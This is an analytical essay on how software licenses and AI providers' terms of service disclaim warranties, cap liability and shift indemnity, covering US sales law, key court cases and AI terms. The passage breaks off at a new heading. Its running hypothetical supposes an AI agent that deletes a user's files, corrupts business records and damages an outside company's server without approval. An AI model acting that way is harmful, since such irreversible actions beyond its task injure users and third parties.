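# Warranty disclaimers in software licenses and AI terms of service

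## How software licenses removed warranties and capped damages

Software companies usually license their programs rather than sell them, so the customer pays for permission to use a copy on conditions the company has written. The standard contract, the end-user license agreement (EULA), usually contains a warranty disclaimer and a liability cap. The disclaimer removes warranties (promises about quality), often with the words "as is". The cap limits how much the customer can recover, whatever the loss. It usually comes with an exclusion of consequential damages, meaning compensation for losses that follow from a failure, such as lost profits. Companies that offer AI models now use much the same clauses in their terms of service.

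In the United States, these clauses depend on state sales law. Every state except Louisiana has adopted a version of Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), which governs sales of goods. Article 2 gives buyers implied warranties, which apply even if the buyer didn't ask for them, but it also lets sellers disclaim them. A lawyer drafting a software license has to account for both the warranties and the rules for disclaiming them.

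### What Article 2 adds to a sale

An implied warranty is a promise about quality that the law adds to a sale unless the contract validly removes it. The most important is the warranty of merchantability in UCC section 2-314, which New York's code includes (New York State Senate, *Implied Warranty*, 2014). When a merchant sells goods of the kind it deals in, the goods must pass without objection in the trade, match any promises on the label, and be fit for their ordinary purposes. This standard is fairly modest, since the UCC's official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its own statute, tie it to the quality the trade generally accepts. A buyer must also prove that the goods fell short and that this caused the loss.

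Section 2-315 of the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty* provisions adds a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose. It arises when the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for and that the buyer is relying on the seller to choose them. A dealer who chooses an estimating program for a builder's network could easily be in that position.

Sellers also make express warranties by stating facts about the goods or promising how the goods will perform. In *UCITA*, a study of software warranties named for a proposed statute, Ayyappan (2001) points out that a seller can make one without using the word "warrant". Sales talk does not count, though courts have trouble distinguishing it from a warranty.

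### Taking the warranties away

Section 2-316, in the New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014), sets out how a seller can exclude implied warranties. To exclude the warranty of merchantability, the seller must mention merchantability by name, and a written exclusion must be conspicuous. An exclusion of the warranty of fitness must be in writing and conspicuous, but it can use general language. Unless the circumstances indicate otherwise, expressions like "as is" or "with all faults" exclude every implied warranty. These rules are why so many licenses put their disclaimers in capital letters, name merchantability, and add "as is".

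The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* explains the Code's rules on wording and prominence as protection against disclaimers that the buyer did not expect or bargain for. It also explains that "as is", in ordinary commercial usage, puts the entire risk as to quality on the buyer. So a buyer who gets proper notice can lose all the implied warranties, however poor the product.

Express warranties are harder to disclaim. If a court cannot reasonably read a promise and a disclaimer together, it disregards the disclaimer. But under the parol evidence rule, a court may refuse to consider earlier promises that contradict a document the parties meant as their complete agreement. Vendors therefore add an integration clause, which states that the license is the complete agreement.

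### Capping whatever is left

A disclaimer stops the seller from owing anything for poor quality, while a cap limits what the buyer gets when the seller breaks a promise. Vendors generally want both, partly because a court might reject the disclaimer and partly because many licenses still include one small warranty, such as a promise that the disk itself is free of defects.

The rules on caps are in section 2-719, which the Hawaii State Legislature's *Contractual modification or limitation of remedy* sets out with the official comments. The parties may limit the buyer to a refund, or to repair and replacement, if the contract expressly makes that remedy the only one. They may also exclude consequential damages. This exclusion often matters far more to a business customer than the refund, because a program that costs a few hundred dollars can spoil a transaction worth millions.

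The Code does set limits:

- **Failure of essential purpose.** If circumstances cause an exclusive remedy to "fail of its essential purpose", the buyer gets the Code's ordinary remedies back. A seller who promises repairs and cannot make them is the usual example. Courts have disagreed about whether a separate exclusion of consequential damages survives when this happens.
- **Personal injury.** Excluding consequential damages for injury to a person from consumer goods is prima facie unconscionable, so the seller has to justify it. Hawaii's annotations mention a pacemaker manufacturer that failed to do so. The Vermont Legislature extended the same presumption to "dangerous instrumentalities". No such presumption protects a commercial loss.
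- **Unconscionability generally.** Under section 2-302, a court may refuse to enforce a clause that was unconscionable when the parties made the contract. The comments in the Hawaii State Legislature's *Unconscionable contract or clause* describe the aim as preventing oppression and unfair surprise. Superior bargaining power is not enough by itself.

These provisions fit together awkwardly. Under the comments on section 2-719, a sale must leave the buyer at least a minimum adequate remedy, but the seller may still disclaim warranties under section 2-316. If a vendor validly disclaims every warranty, the buyer has no warranty claim to which the minimum remedy could apply.

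### How packaged software became "goods"

All of this applies only to goods, which Article 2 defines as movable things. Software was an uncertain case because its value lies in intangible code and vendors mostly called their transactions licenses rather than sales.

Courts that treated software as a good under Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code relied mainly on the physical disk it came on. In *RRX Industries v. Lab-Con* (1985), as Ayyappan recounts, the Ninth Circuit asked which part of a contract for a medical software system predominated, and found that it was the sale and that maintenance was incidental. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), the Third Circuit compared a program to music, which becomes a good when a performance is recorded on a compact disc. The court also saw a benefit in having one uniform law for an important industry. In *Data Processing Services v. L.H. Smith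 Oil*, however, an Indiana court found that a contract for a custom-written system was for services, because the customer was paying for the programmer's skill and knowledge. One count that Ayyappan cites put the decisions at about five to one in favor of Article 2.

The reasoning suited boxed software sold in stores. It applies less clearly to software that customers use without receiving a copy, and whether a hosted AI model counts as goods is a separate question for the courts.

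### Terms the buyer sees after paying

A disclaimer also has to be part of the contract. Software vendors often put theirs on or inside the package, where the buyer might see it only after ordering and paying. Two federal appeals courts viewed that practice very differently.

*Step-Saver Data Sys., Inc. v. Wyse Tech* (1991), which Judge Wisdom wrote for the Third Circuit, concerned a company that assembled computer systems for doctors' and lawyers' offices. Over several months, Step-Saver bought 142 copies of a program from The Software Link (TSL). For each order, Step-Saver telephoned, TSL promised to ship, and the two exchanged a purchase order and an invoice. Neither company mentioned a disclaimer in those exchanges, but each package carried a license that disclaimed every warranty except one on the disks, excluded damages, and treated opening the box as acceptance. Wisdom noted that vendors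 had first adopted such licenses to stop rental shops from buying programs and lending them to people who would copy them.

When the systems malfunctioned, at least twelve customers sued Step-Saver, which then sued TSL. The court applied section 2-207 of the Code, which deals with forms that add terms to an existing deal. Under the older common law, the terms of whoever sent the last form, typically the seller, tended to prevail. Section 2-207 rejects that result. Between merchants, an added term that materially alters the bargain does not become part of the contract, and the court found that the disclaimer and the limit on remedies would both materially alter it. TSL had also twice asked Step-Saver to sign similar terms and kept shipping after Step-Saver refused both times, which weakened TSL's case. TSL warned of damage to the software industry, and the court suggested that it take the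 argument to a legislature.

Step-Saver had won only the chance to prove its warranty claims against TSL. Such claims could be hard to prove, as its claim against Wyse, which made the terminals, shows. The terminal's CAPS LOCK indicator could fall out of step with what the computer was doing, so a user might type a whole document in the wrong case. But the merchantability claim failed because competing terminals had the same problem with TSL's program and Wyse had built its terminal to the industry standard.

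The Seventh Circuit decided *ProCD, Incorporated, v. Zeidenberg* five years later, in 1996. ProCD had spent more than $10 million compiling a database from over 3,000 telephone directories. It sold a consumer version for about $150, under a license that barred commercial use. Matthew Zeidenberg bought a copy in a shop and resold the data online. He argued that the contract was complete once he had paid, before he could read the license inside the box.

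The court disagreed. It reasoned that a seller may decide what counts as acceptance, and that ProCD had invited the buyer to accept by using the program after a chance to read the terms. The box gave notice that there was a license, the program displayed it on screen and would not continue without acceptance, and a buyer who objected could return the package for a refund. On this view, the contract forms after payment, so the license is part of the original deal, not a later addition. The judges noted that insurance policies and airline tickets work similarly.

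*ProCD* became a basis for enforcing software disclaimers, although the case was about a restriction on use and nobody had challenged the license terms as unfair. The judges remarked that without such terms, sellers would face broad warranties and consequential damages that would raise prices sharply. They acknowledged that a merchantability disclaimer must still be conspicuous.

The court's treatment of *Step-Saver* in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* is open to question. It set section 2-207 aside because its case involved only one form, but the official comment that Judge Wisdom quoted in *Step-Saver* covers deals in which "one or more" of the parties later send a form. The cases are probably better distinguished on their facts. Step-Saver and TSL agreed on a deal by telephone before any license appeared, while the box Zeidenberg picked up announced that the software came with a license.

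### A $1.95 million error and a refund

In 2000, the Washington Supreme Court applied *ProCD*'s reasoning to a serious commercial loss in *M.A. Mortenson Company, Inc. v. Timberline Software Corporation* (reproduced on FindLaw). Mortenson, a nationwide construction contractor, ordered eight copies of Timberline's bidding software in July 1993 through a local dealer, who signed Mortenson's purchase order. The license came with the software, on the diskette pouches and inside the manuals. It excluded lost profits and other consequential damages, and capped Timberline's liability at the license fee.

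That December Mortenson used the program to prepare a bid for work at a Seattle hospital. The program gave the error message "Abort: Cannot find alternate" 19 times on the day of the bid. Mortenson submitted the bid anyway, won the job, and then learned that the bid was about $1.95 million lower than intended. The bid was for some $70 million, according to ENR's *Liability Disclaimers Lead Way As Digital Age Issues Weigh In*, so the error was just under 3 percent.

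An internal Timberline memorandum dated May 1993, before Mortenson's order, emerged during the lawsuit. It described a bug that appeared under four unusual conditions. Timberline had sent a newer version of the software to some of the other customers who encountered the bug.

The court still ruled against Mortenson without a trial. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that nobody at Mortenson had seen the license, but held that the company assented to it by using the software. They called this a "layered contract", formed in stages. They distinguished *Step-Saver* because Step-Saver was a reseller that had refused similar terms, while Mortenson was the end user and had used Timberline's licensed software since at least 1990. They also relied on undisputed evidence that such licenses were standard throughout the industry.

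The court next considered whether the clause was unconscionable. In a purely commercial deal, Washington law presumes that an exclusion of damages is fair, and the customer has to show otherwise. Mortenson pointed to the defect that Timberline had not disclosed. The court answered that unconscionability is judged as of the time of contracting, and that a hidden defect that emerges later does not make a standard clause unconscionable. The clause was also not hidden in fine print, and Mortenson was an experienced buyer. Timberline's liability therefore could not exceed the license fee.

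The dissent argued that Mortenson's purchase order was the offer, that the dealer accepted it by signing, and that the license arrived afterwards as a proposal to change a finished contract. It would have had a trial court decide whether Mortenson ever agreed to that change. That reading seems the more natural account of how the two companies did business, but the majority's reading is the law in Washington. Even the trial judge who ruled for Timberline had said that the outcome might have been different in 1985.

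The court did not have to decide whether software is goods, because both sides agreed that Article 2 applied. The same was true in *Step-Saver*.

### Why tort law offered little help

The economic loss rule generally prevents a customer in Mortenson's position from avoiding the contract by suing for negligence or under strict liability, which makes the maker of a defective product liable for harm without proof of carelessness. Under the rule, a person usually cannot recover in tort from a product's maker for pure economic loss, meaning financial loss not caused by injury to a person or damage to property other than the product. The US Supreme Court adopted a well-known version in *East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), a maritime case about ship turbines that damaged only themselves. States have their own versions, with differing exceptions.

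The main argument for the rule is that contracts handle such losses better. A contractor knows what a wrong bid would cost it, and the software vendor usually does not, so the two can agree on who bears the risk and adjust the price. That works well enough when a buyer can negotiate. With a standard form, the rule leaves the customer with only a contract from which the vendor has already removed the warranties and most of the damages. The rule covers most software failures, because people lose money and time when software fails. Timberline's lawyers had also guarded against tort claims, since the license excluded liability for negligence and "strict tort" by name.

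Buyers can often still sue for fraud, but fraud is hard to prove. Step-Saver alleged that TSL had lied about compatibility, and one of TSL's founders testified that he knew of no program "completely compatible" with its product. The Third Circuit upheld judgment for TSL on the fraud claim because the sales staff had promised compatibility in the practical, everyday sense, and the testimony was not clear and convincing evidence that they knew this was false.

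### Promises on the website, disclaimers in the license

The Seventh Circuit said in *ProCD* that competition among vendors, rather than judges, protects consumers from bad terms. Hillman and Barakat (2009), in *Warranties and Disclaimers in the Electronic Age*, collected evidence relevant to that claim. They took Amazon's 100 best-selling software titles on November 5, 2007 and looked for each one's EULA. For 34 titles, the license was not on the company's website. After also dropping 12 upgrades and multi-user versions, they had 54 titles from 15 companies.

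In 53 of the 54, the EULA disclaimed express warranties that the company had made on its own website. Apple advertised that its Leopard operating system would let a customer "run Windows on your Mac", but the license warranted only the disk and provided the software "as is". Microsoft offered more with Office, warranting that the program would perform substantially as described in the materials supplied with it, but it gave no other express warranty, so a website promise that Office supported PDF files counted only if those materials repeated it. In 14 of the licenses the wording was ambiguous, but according to the paper, courts would probably read it as a disclaimer too.

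The sample covers popular consumer products at one point in time, and it shows what their licenses contained, not how companies treated people who complained. Hillman and Barakat accept that many successful firms stand behind their products regardless of the license terms, and several products came with a money-back guarantee. Vendors seem unlikely to compete on a term that almost all of them write the same way, that many customers could not find before buying, and that few people read, though the near-uniform disclaimers could also mean that buyers prefer a lower price to a warranty. As a modest remedy, Hillman and Barakat wanted companies to post their terms before the sale and draw attention to the disclaimers, which they called the best of several imperfect options.

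### The attempt at a separate statute

By the mid-1990s many lawyers agreed that Article 2 was a poor fit for software. The American Law Institute and the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, which draft model laws, were already working on a new Article 2B that would have expressly validated standard-form licenses. The trial judge in *ProCD* took that proposal as an admission that such licenses were invalid under existing law, but the appeals court rejected that inference.

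Critics thought the draft favored the industry, and the Institute withdrew. The Conference continued alone and renamed the project the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). According to Ayyappan, opponents told state legislatures that UCITA would let vendors disclaim warranties without adequate notice and would take software out of the reach of existing consumer protection laws. Supporters replied that UCITA was a commercial statute meant to clear up uncertainty, and that consumer protection belonged in laws written for that purpose.

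Only Virginia and Maryland enacted the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act. Courts elsewhere kept applying Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code to software by analogy, and the American Law Institute later issued non-binding principles for software contracts.

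## Reading an AI provider's terms clause by clause

A reader can check the clauses in an AI provider's terms in this order: the warranty disclaimer, the excluded damages, the liability cap, the indemnity (one party's promise to pay third-party claims against the other), and the rule on where disputes are resolved.

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individual users of ChatGPT outside Europe, took effect on January 1, 2026. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), which are part of the same contract, changed on November 13, 2026. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), which cover individual users of Claude, took effect on October 8, 2025. ConductAtlas, which monitors companies' terms, had recorded no change to Anthropic's document when it last captured it on October 21, 2026, and no change to OpenAI's indemnity clause over four months of monitoring that began in July. Neither record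 covers December, so a user with a claim should check the date at the top of the document.

A hypothetical case makes the clauses easier to compare. A subscriber in the United States has paid $20 a month for a year for an AI agent that can work on the subscriber's computer. Four things go wrong:

- The agent deletes family photos, which cost $3,000 to restore.
- It corrupts business records, at a cost of $40,000.
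- The subscriber follows its advice and is injured, with losses of $200,000.
- It damages the server of a company that never agreed to the terms, which costs that company $60,000.

The losses come to $303,000, of which $243,000 falls on the subscriber.

### "As is" and excluded damages

OpenAI provides its services "as is" and disclaims all warranties, naming merchantability and fitness for a particular purpose. Anthropic does the same and adds "as available". Both companies put the disclaimer in capital letters, and Anthropic says it does so "to make sure that you see it". This wording follows the Article 2 rules on disclaimers. Both contracts also include an integration clause, which software vendors relied on to exclude earlier promises from the deal.

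The providers have added a few items to the list of warranties that software licenses disclaim. Anthropic disclaims warranties of accuracy, reliability, security and privacy. OpenAI does not warrant that its services will be accurate or that "content" will not be lost or altered. It defines content as what users put into the service and what they get back, which suits a chatbot better than an agent. Photos on the subscriber's own disk may not count as content, but the general disclaimer would still apply to them.

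The two companies differ more on damages. OpenAI excludes indirect and consequential damages, including those for loss of profits, goodwill, use or data, but allows direct damages up to the cap. The company could therefore argue that it owes nothing for the photos or the business records, because both are lost data. The subscriber could reply that the clause covers lost data only when the loss is indirect, and that deleting a file clearly causes a direct loss.

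Anthropic excludes direct damages too, whether the claim is for breach of contract, negligence, strict liability or anything else. Read literally, this exclusion leaves nothing for the liability cap to limit, so the cap is presumably a fallback in case a court rejects the exclusion.

### What the cap would pay

OpenAI limits its total liability to the greater of $100 and what the user paid for the service in the 12 months before the liability arose. Anthropic uses the greater of $100 and the previous six months' payments.

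| What the user has paid | Cap under OpenAI's terms | Cap under Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|
| $20 a month for a year | $240 | $120 |
| $20 a month for three months | $100 | $100 |
| Nothing | $100 | $100 |

Each cap covers all of a user's claims together. The subscriber's own losses of $243,000 are about a thousand times OpenAI's cap and about two thousand times Anthropic's. Restoring the photos alone would cost 12.5 times OpenAI's cap and 25 times Anthropic's. A subscriber whose losses fall under the exclusions could receive less than the cap.

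Timberline, the company whose bidding software failed in the Mortenson case, capped its liability at the license fee. A subscription has no single price, so AI providers count only the fees paid in a set period before the loss. A customer who has paid $20 a month for three years has spent $720, but the cap would be $240 if the period is 12 months or $120 if it is six. The $100 minimum mostly helps free users and recent subscribers.

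The difference in wording between the two liability caps could matter more than the number of months. OpenAI's cap applies to liability "under these Terms" and does not mention negligence. An injured subscriber could argue that a negligence claim arises outside the terms, so the cap does not apply. Anthropic's cap leaves less room for that argument because it expressly covers tort claims, including negligence, that relate in any way to the service.

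### Who pays when an outsider sues

The company with the damaged server has no contract with the provider. If it sues the provider for $60,000, the provider may invoke the indemnity and ask the subscriber to pay.

OpenAI asks for an indemnity only from a user who is "a business or organization". The indemnity covers third-party claims arising from use of the services, including attorneys' fees. A person who uses ChatGPT only at home owes no indemnity under this clause. The subscriber in the example is harder to classify, because someone who keeps business records on a personal account might count as a business, a term the clause does not define.

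Anthropic requires every user to indemnify it for losses related to the user's access to the service or to anything the agent does, even if the user did nothing wrong. The liability cap doesn't limit this obligation, since it applies only to what Anthropic owes the user. If Anthropic enforced every clause, the subscriber would bear $243,000 in personal losses and the $60,000 server claim, less $120. That comes to $302,880, plus Anthropic's legal costs. Under OpenAI's terms, a subscriber who did not count as a business would bear $242,760. In either case, the server's owner might also sue the subscriber directly.

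### Arbitration or a San Francisco court

OpenAI bars class actions and requires users to take disputes to binding arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a judge and jury. When 25 or more people with the same or similar lawyers file similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration company handles them in batches of up to 50. Users can opt out of arbitration within 30 days of opening an account, and either side can take an individual claim to small claims court. Small claims court might suit the $3,000 claim for the photos, although the cap would still apply.

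Anthropic's consumer terms have no arbitration clause and no ban on class actions, so a jury trial and a class action remain possible. They send all disputes to state or federal courts in San Francisco, under California law, so a user in another state would have to sue far from home for what may be a $120 claim. The terms make it easier for Anthropic to act against a user who breaks its usage rules, because the user agrees in advance that it may seek a court order without proving actual damage.

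### Checking the output and answering for the agent

Most of these clauses could have appeared in a software license from the 1990s. The newer provisions cover what users must do with a model's output and who is responsible for an agent's conduct.

OpenAI's users must evaluate output for accuracy before using or sharing it, with human review where appropriate. They agree not to rely on it as a sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. They also may not use output about a person for decisions with a legal or material effect on that person, such as those about credit, jobs, housing or medical care. OpenAI adds in its *Service terms* that it does not intend its services for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Anthropic tells users not to rely on outputs without independently confirming them, and bars them from relying on the service to buy or sell securities.

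These duties go further than a disclaimer, because they give the provider a reason to blame the user. If the subscriber's injury came from medical advice, either provider could point out that the subscriber had agreed to check the advice or consult a professional. The duties also poorly suit products that people buy largely to save work.

The provisions on agents are the clearest departure from older licenses. Anthropic defines "Actions" as steps that the service takes on a user's behalf, such as manipulating software or interacting with other systems. Users are responsible for all Actions and acknowledge that these may not "operate as you intended". Software customers used to look to the vendor for warranties, but these terms also require users to warrant that directing Claude to take Actions will not break the law.

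OpenAI took a similar position in the fall of 2026. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), published on September 29, describes dots as always-on agents, each with its own computer, that work across the apps a user connects. ConductAtlas recorded new terms for dots the next day. The current *Service terms* make users responsible for what dots and related agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and require users to give clear instructions, set limits and review the agents' actions.

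The subscriber could have set limits in advance, but could not have reviewed the deletion before it happened unless the agent stopped to ask. A duty to check a draft before sending it is much easier to meet. Providers design the agents and decide when the agents stop to ask for approval. Users can adjust some of those settings, but the terms make them responsible for the result either way.

### Different terms for Europeans and businesses

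OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* apply in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. ConductAtlas had recorded no change to them by October 21, 2026. For consumers, OpenAI commits to providing the service with "reasonable skill and care", and users can sue in their local courts under their own country's law. The consumer terms contain no "as is" clause, dollar cap, indemnity or arbitration requirement. If OpenAI has acted with professional diligence, it accepts responsibility only for losses that its breach of the terms caused or that were reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to them. A user could argue that errors are foreseeable because OpenAI warns about them in the same terms.

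An addendum restores much of the American version for commercial use, including the exclusion of consequential damages, the cap of $100 or 12 months' fees, California law and, for businesses and organizations, the indemnity. If the subscriber lived in Dublin, the consumer terms would probably cover the photos and the addendum would cover the $40,000 in business records, although the same agent caused both losses on the same account. OpenAI offers much the same service in Europe and the United States, so the difference in terms probably reflects what each legal system allows more than what the technology can do. Anthropic also has a separate version of its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), issued by Anthropic Ireland.

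Business customers pay more and get somewhat better terms. According to a machine-written summary by ConductAtlas, OpenAI's current business terms cap liability at the previous 12 months' fees, exclude consequential damages for both sides, and require arbitration. A company that spends $100,000 a year could therefore recover up to $100,000. An older version of OpenAI's *Business Terms* also included a small warranty that the services would conform in all material respects to their documentation. Its limits applied "despite any failure of essential purpose", a phrase that directly addresses the Article 2 rule on failed remedies.

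The main benefit for businesses is an indemnity from the provider. OpenAI's *Service terms* protect API customers (developers who build the company's models into their own products) and Enterprise customers against third-party claims that output infringes intellectual property rights. The indemnity does not apply if the customer should have known that the output was likely to infringe, ignored relevant filters or citations, or modified the output. It also excludes beta services and trademark claims over the use of output in trade.

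The indemnity for outputs covers only intellectual property claims, so it would not help with the damaged server even if the customer met every condition. OpenAI has taken on a risk that worries corporate buyers and that it can partly control through filters. Its terms for individual users do not include this indemnity.

### How widely providers use these clauses

*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the consumer terms for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Le Chat as they stood on November 6, 2025, from the position of a consumer in the EU. Two people read each service's documents, 21 in all, and answered 59 questions about them. In 86 instances they gave different answers or one missed something, and a colleague with experience of legal terms helped them resolve these.

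All six services had warranty disclaimers, and none gave any assurance about accuracy, performance or stability. Paying customers got no more assurance than free users. The terms also made users solely responsible for keeping outputs within the provider's rules, although users have little information about the model or control over it. Pandit and colleagues summarize an earlier study of 13 providers by Edwards and colleagues, which found that the terms placed the risk of copyright infringement, privacy breaches and illegal content on the user.

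The finding on disclaimers is probably reliable, since they are easy to spot. But the same check mark can cover disclaimers of very different strength. ChatGPT gets the same mark as the others, even though OpenAI's current European terms promise reasonable skill and care. Coding the text also cannot establish whether a court would enforce a clause, or whether a provider has ever invoked it against a customer, for example by demanding payment under an indemnity.

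Treude (2026), in *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering*, found more variation among coding tools. The study compared 14 documents covering nine tools, using versions available in February 2026. Providers generally gave users rights in the output and made them responsible for its correctness and legality. They differed on who pays when someone sues:

- Replit requires users to cover any loss it suffers because of their use of the platform.
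- Cursor's indemnity covers claims from unauthorized use, legal violations and content that users submit.
- JetBrains requires one for claims about a user's inputs and outputs.
- OpenAI offers some business customers protection, on the conditions described above.

Treude presents Anthropic mainly as a company that caps its liability. This understates what Anthropic asks of users, because the same section of its terms contains an indemnity roughly as broad as Replit's. The comparison is also uneven because Treude represents Amazon's tool only by a service level agreement, which covers the level of service a provider commits to.

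Treude also observes that these contracts treat whatever an agent does as the user's own use of the product, no matter how much it did unsupervised. This makes sense for a programmer who approves each suggested line of code, but it is harder to justify for a subscriber whose agent damaged another company's server.

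## Judging whether the terms would hold in a US court

A court could reach very different results on the four losses in the hypothetical case, even though they all involve one account. A judge would first ask whether the person suing had agreed to the provider's terms, then whether sales law applies to the service, whether the loss is financial or physical, and whether the AI is a product.

### Who agreed to the terms

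In *ProCD*, the software displayed the license and would not run until the buyer accepted it. Many websites ask for less. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?*, an article by a law firm, describes the four kinds of online agreement that California courts recognize:

- **Browsewrap.** The site treats browsing as acceptance.
- **Sign-in wrap.** A notice on the sign-up page links to the terms and says that signing up means accepting them.
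- **Clickwrap.** The user has to click "I agree".
- **Scrollwrap.** The user has to scroll through the whole text before clicking.

Courts look for reasonable notice and an act that shows agreement, so browsewrap is the hardest to enforce. A user who had reasonable notice can be bound by the terms even without reading them.

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, lost on this point twice in 2026. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a user alleged that Grok had disclosed private information, and xAI tried to move the case to Texas under its terms. The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Grok's TOS Formation Failed*, explains why a California federal judge refused on August 13. Someone who opens an account and uses it repeatedly should expect some terms, but xAI had put the notice at the bottom of the sign-up page, in light gray and white on black. It also came after a line for people who already had accounts, and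 a new user would have no reason to read past that line.

Judge Noël Wise adopted this reasoning on October 22 in refusing to send *Rose v. X.AI*, a proposed class action over automatic renewals, to arbitration. According to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026), Devin Rose had paid for a subscription, but xAI based its arbitration request on the free account he had opened four months earlier. Wise noted that companies had won earlier cases in which users had to check a box or tap a button to acknowledge the terms.

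Neither ruling was about a liability cap, but the reasoning would still apply to one, because a cap is part of the contract the user never accepted. But these are trial court decisions, and xAI could fix the problem by having users tick a checkbox to accept the terms. Proskauer, another law firm, reports that in *Beckett v. Bitcoin Depot* (2026), which did not involve AI, a court sent a scam victim to arbitration because the victim had accepted clickwrap terms at a Bitcoin machine.

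Whether ChatGPT's terms would hold is less certain. Its homepage tells visitors that they agree to the terms by sending a message, and Frankfurt Kurnit points out that a visitor could send one without noticing the statement. The subscriber in the hypothetical case opened an account and paid for a year, so the provider had better opportunities to give notice. Whether it gave adequate notice depends on how the sign-up and payment screens looked at the time, so a subscriber with a claim has reason to look for copies.

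Accepting one version of the terms may not settle whether a later version applies. *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI* (Newman and Sawicki, 2026) examined the terms of 86 AI tools and found that 96.5 percent let one party change them without the other's consent. Newman and Sawicki write that most US courts enforce such clauses, especially if the company has to give some notice. But in *Trimble v. Entrata* (2026), the Fourth Circuit did not enforce such a clause in a rent-payment site's terms. It held that the site's promise to arbitrate was illusory under Maryland law because the company could change the promise at any time without notice.

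California law generally lets a minor cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterward, and if the minor dies in that period, the heirs can cancel it. Bot Mutiny notes that a parent suing OpenAI on behalf of two children in Hawaii goes further, alleging in an October 2026 complaint that ChatGPT's terms are void for minors. If the subscriber were 16, the provider could lose the cap and the indemnity along with the rest of the contract.

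The company with the damaged server has the strongest position against the terms. It never made a contract with the provider, so the disclaimer, the cap and any arbitration clause do not bind it, but it still needs a valid tort claim. In a lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that the attack was unforeseeable and that it owed nobody a warning, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Those defenses do not depend on the terms. If the server's owner won, the provider could still seek reimbursement from the subscriber under the indemnity.

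### Whether a hosted model counts as goods

If the subscriber did agree to the terms, the next question is whether there were any implied warranties to disclaim, since Article 2's apply only to goods. Fortnow and Kim, a computer scientist and a law professor, think a robot or a self-driving car would qualify but standalone AI software would not, because it is not a movable thing (*Contract and Commercial Law Challenges with AI Products and Services*).

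When a deal mixes goods and services, as many do, most courts ask which part predominates. The Ninth Circuit did this in *RRX*, and the 2022 amendments to the Code add a similar test to Article 2 in states that adopt them. A court can also apply Article 2 by analogy. A court that did so in 1986 warned against "the tyranny of labels" such as "sale" and "buyer".

A court could treat any part of the agent that runs on the subscriber's computer as goods. But the monthly fee mainly buys access to a model on the provider's servers, so a court would more likely treat the subscription as a service. In that case there may be no implied warranty of merchantability, and the "as is" clause would have little to disclaim.

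If Article 2 doesn't apply, its limits on disclaimers and caps don't protect the subscriber. A claim for the photos or the business records would then have to rest on an express promise, a general duty of care, or whatever the state's law implies into service contracts, and the cap could limit all of those. If Article 2 does apply, the disclaimer will probably satisfy it. Newman and Sawicki found warranty exclusions in 97.7 percent of the terms they studied, and the wording generally met the Code's requirements. The subscriber gets little or no warranty either way, so the debate over goods and services probably matters less for AI terms than the attention it gets suggests.

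### Financial loss and physical injury

Providers' terms are strongest against claims for purely financial losses, such as the $40,000 in business records. The economic loss rule would probably block a tort claim, leaving the subscriber with only a contract claim. Newman and Sawicki report that US courts generally enforce liability caps, which appear in 83.7 percent of the terms in their sample. Courts also generally enforce exclusions of consequential damages between businesses, but the law is less settled for terms aimed at consumers.

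A cap is a ceiling on damages, so their treatment of it as a kind of liquidated damages clause needs some care. Courts uphold such a clause if it is a reasonable estimate of the likely loss, and nobody would offer $240 as an estimate of what a malfunctioning agent might cost. A customer is more likely to attack a cap as unconscionable. Mortenson, a large contractor, failed with that argument. An individual who accepted a standard form would have a better chance, although using a personal account for business weakens the case.

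OpenAI and Anthropic both choose California law in their US consumer terms. Section 1668 of the California Civil Code bars contracts that excuse a party from liability for its own fraud or willful injury, and the California Supreme Court held in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025) that it also bars caps on damages for willful injury. This would help a subscriber who could prove that the provider harmed them on purpose, but it would do little for one harmed by an ordinary software error.

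The photos are harder to classify because courts have disagreed about whether lost data is property damage. If it is, the subscriber might avoid the economic loss rule and sue for negligence, but the provider could still invoke the cap.

For the $200,000 injury, the main authority is section 18 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, which the American Law Institute published in 1998. A restatement summarizes court decisions and is not binding, but judges often follow it. Under section 18, disclaimers, limits on remedies and waivers "do not bar or reduce otherwise valid products-liability claims" for harm to people from new products. The reasoning is that ordinary buyers lack the information and bargaining power to protect themselves. The Institute left open whether buyers who have both could accept less protection in return for some benefit.

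California had reached a similar result decades earlier in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor Co.* (1964), a case about a new car with faulty brakes. The state's Supreme Court held that a dealer's contract could not limit the dealer's strict liability for the buyer's injuries.

If the subscriber has a valid product claim, neither the disclaimer nor the cap should reduce it. The subscriber would still have to prove a defect and show that it caused the injury, and the provider could argue that the subscriber caused the injury by ignoring warnings to check the advice. Section 18 does not cover where the case is heard, so an arbitration clause might still apply.

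Section 18 does not cover negligence claims that do not involve a product. Newman and Sawicki found that 84.9 percent of the terms tried to block negligence claims, and they write that courts increasingly enforce such clauses. An injured user therefore has a strong reason to argue that the AI is a product.

The server owner's tort claim also depends on the kind of damage. If the agent ruined hardware, the owner has suffered property damage and can sue in tort. If the server only went offline and the $60,000 is lost business, the economic loss rule may defeat the claim even though the owner never agreed to any terms.

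### Product, information or speech

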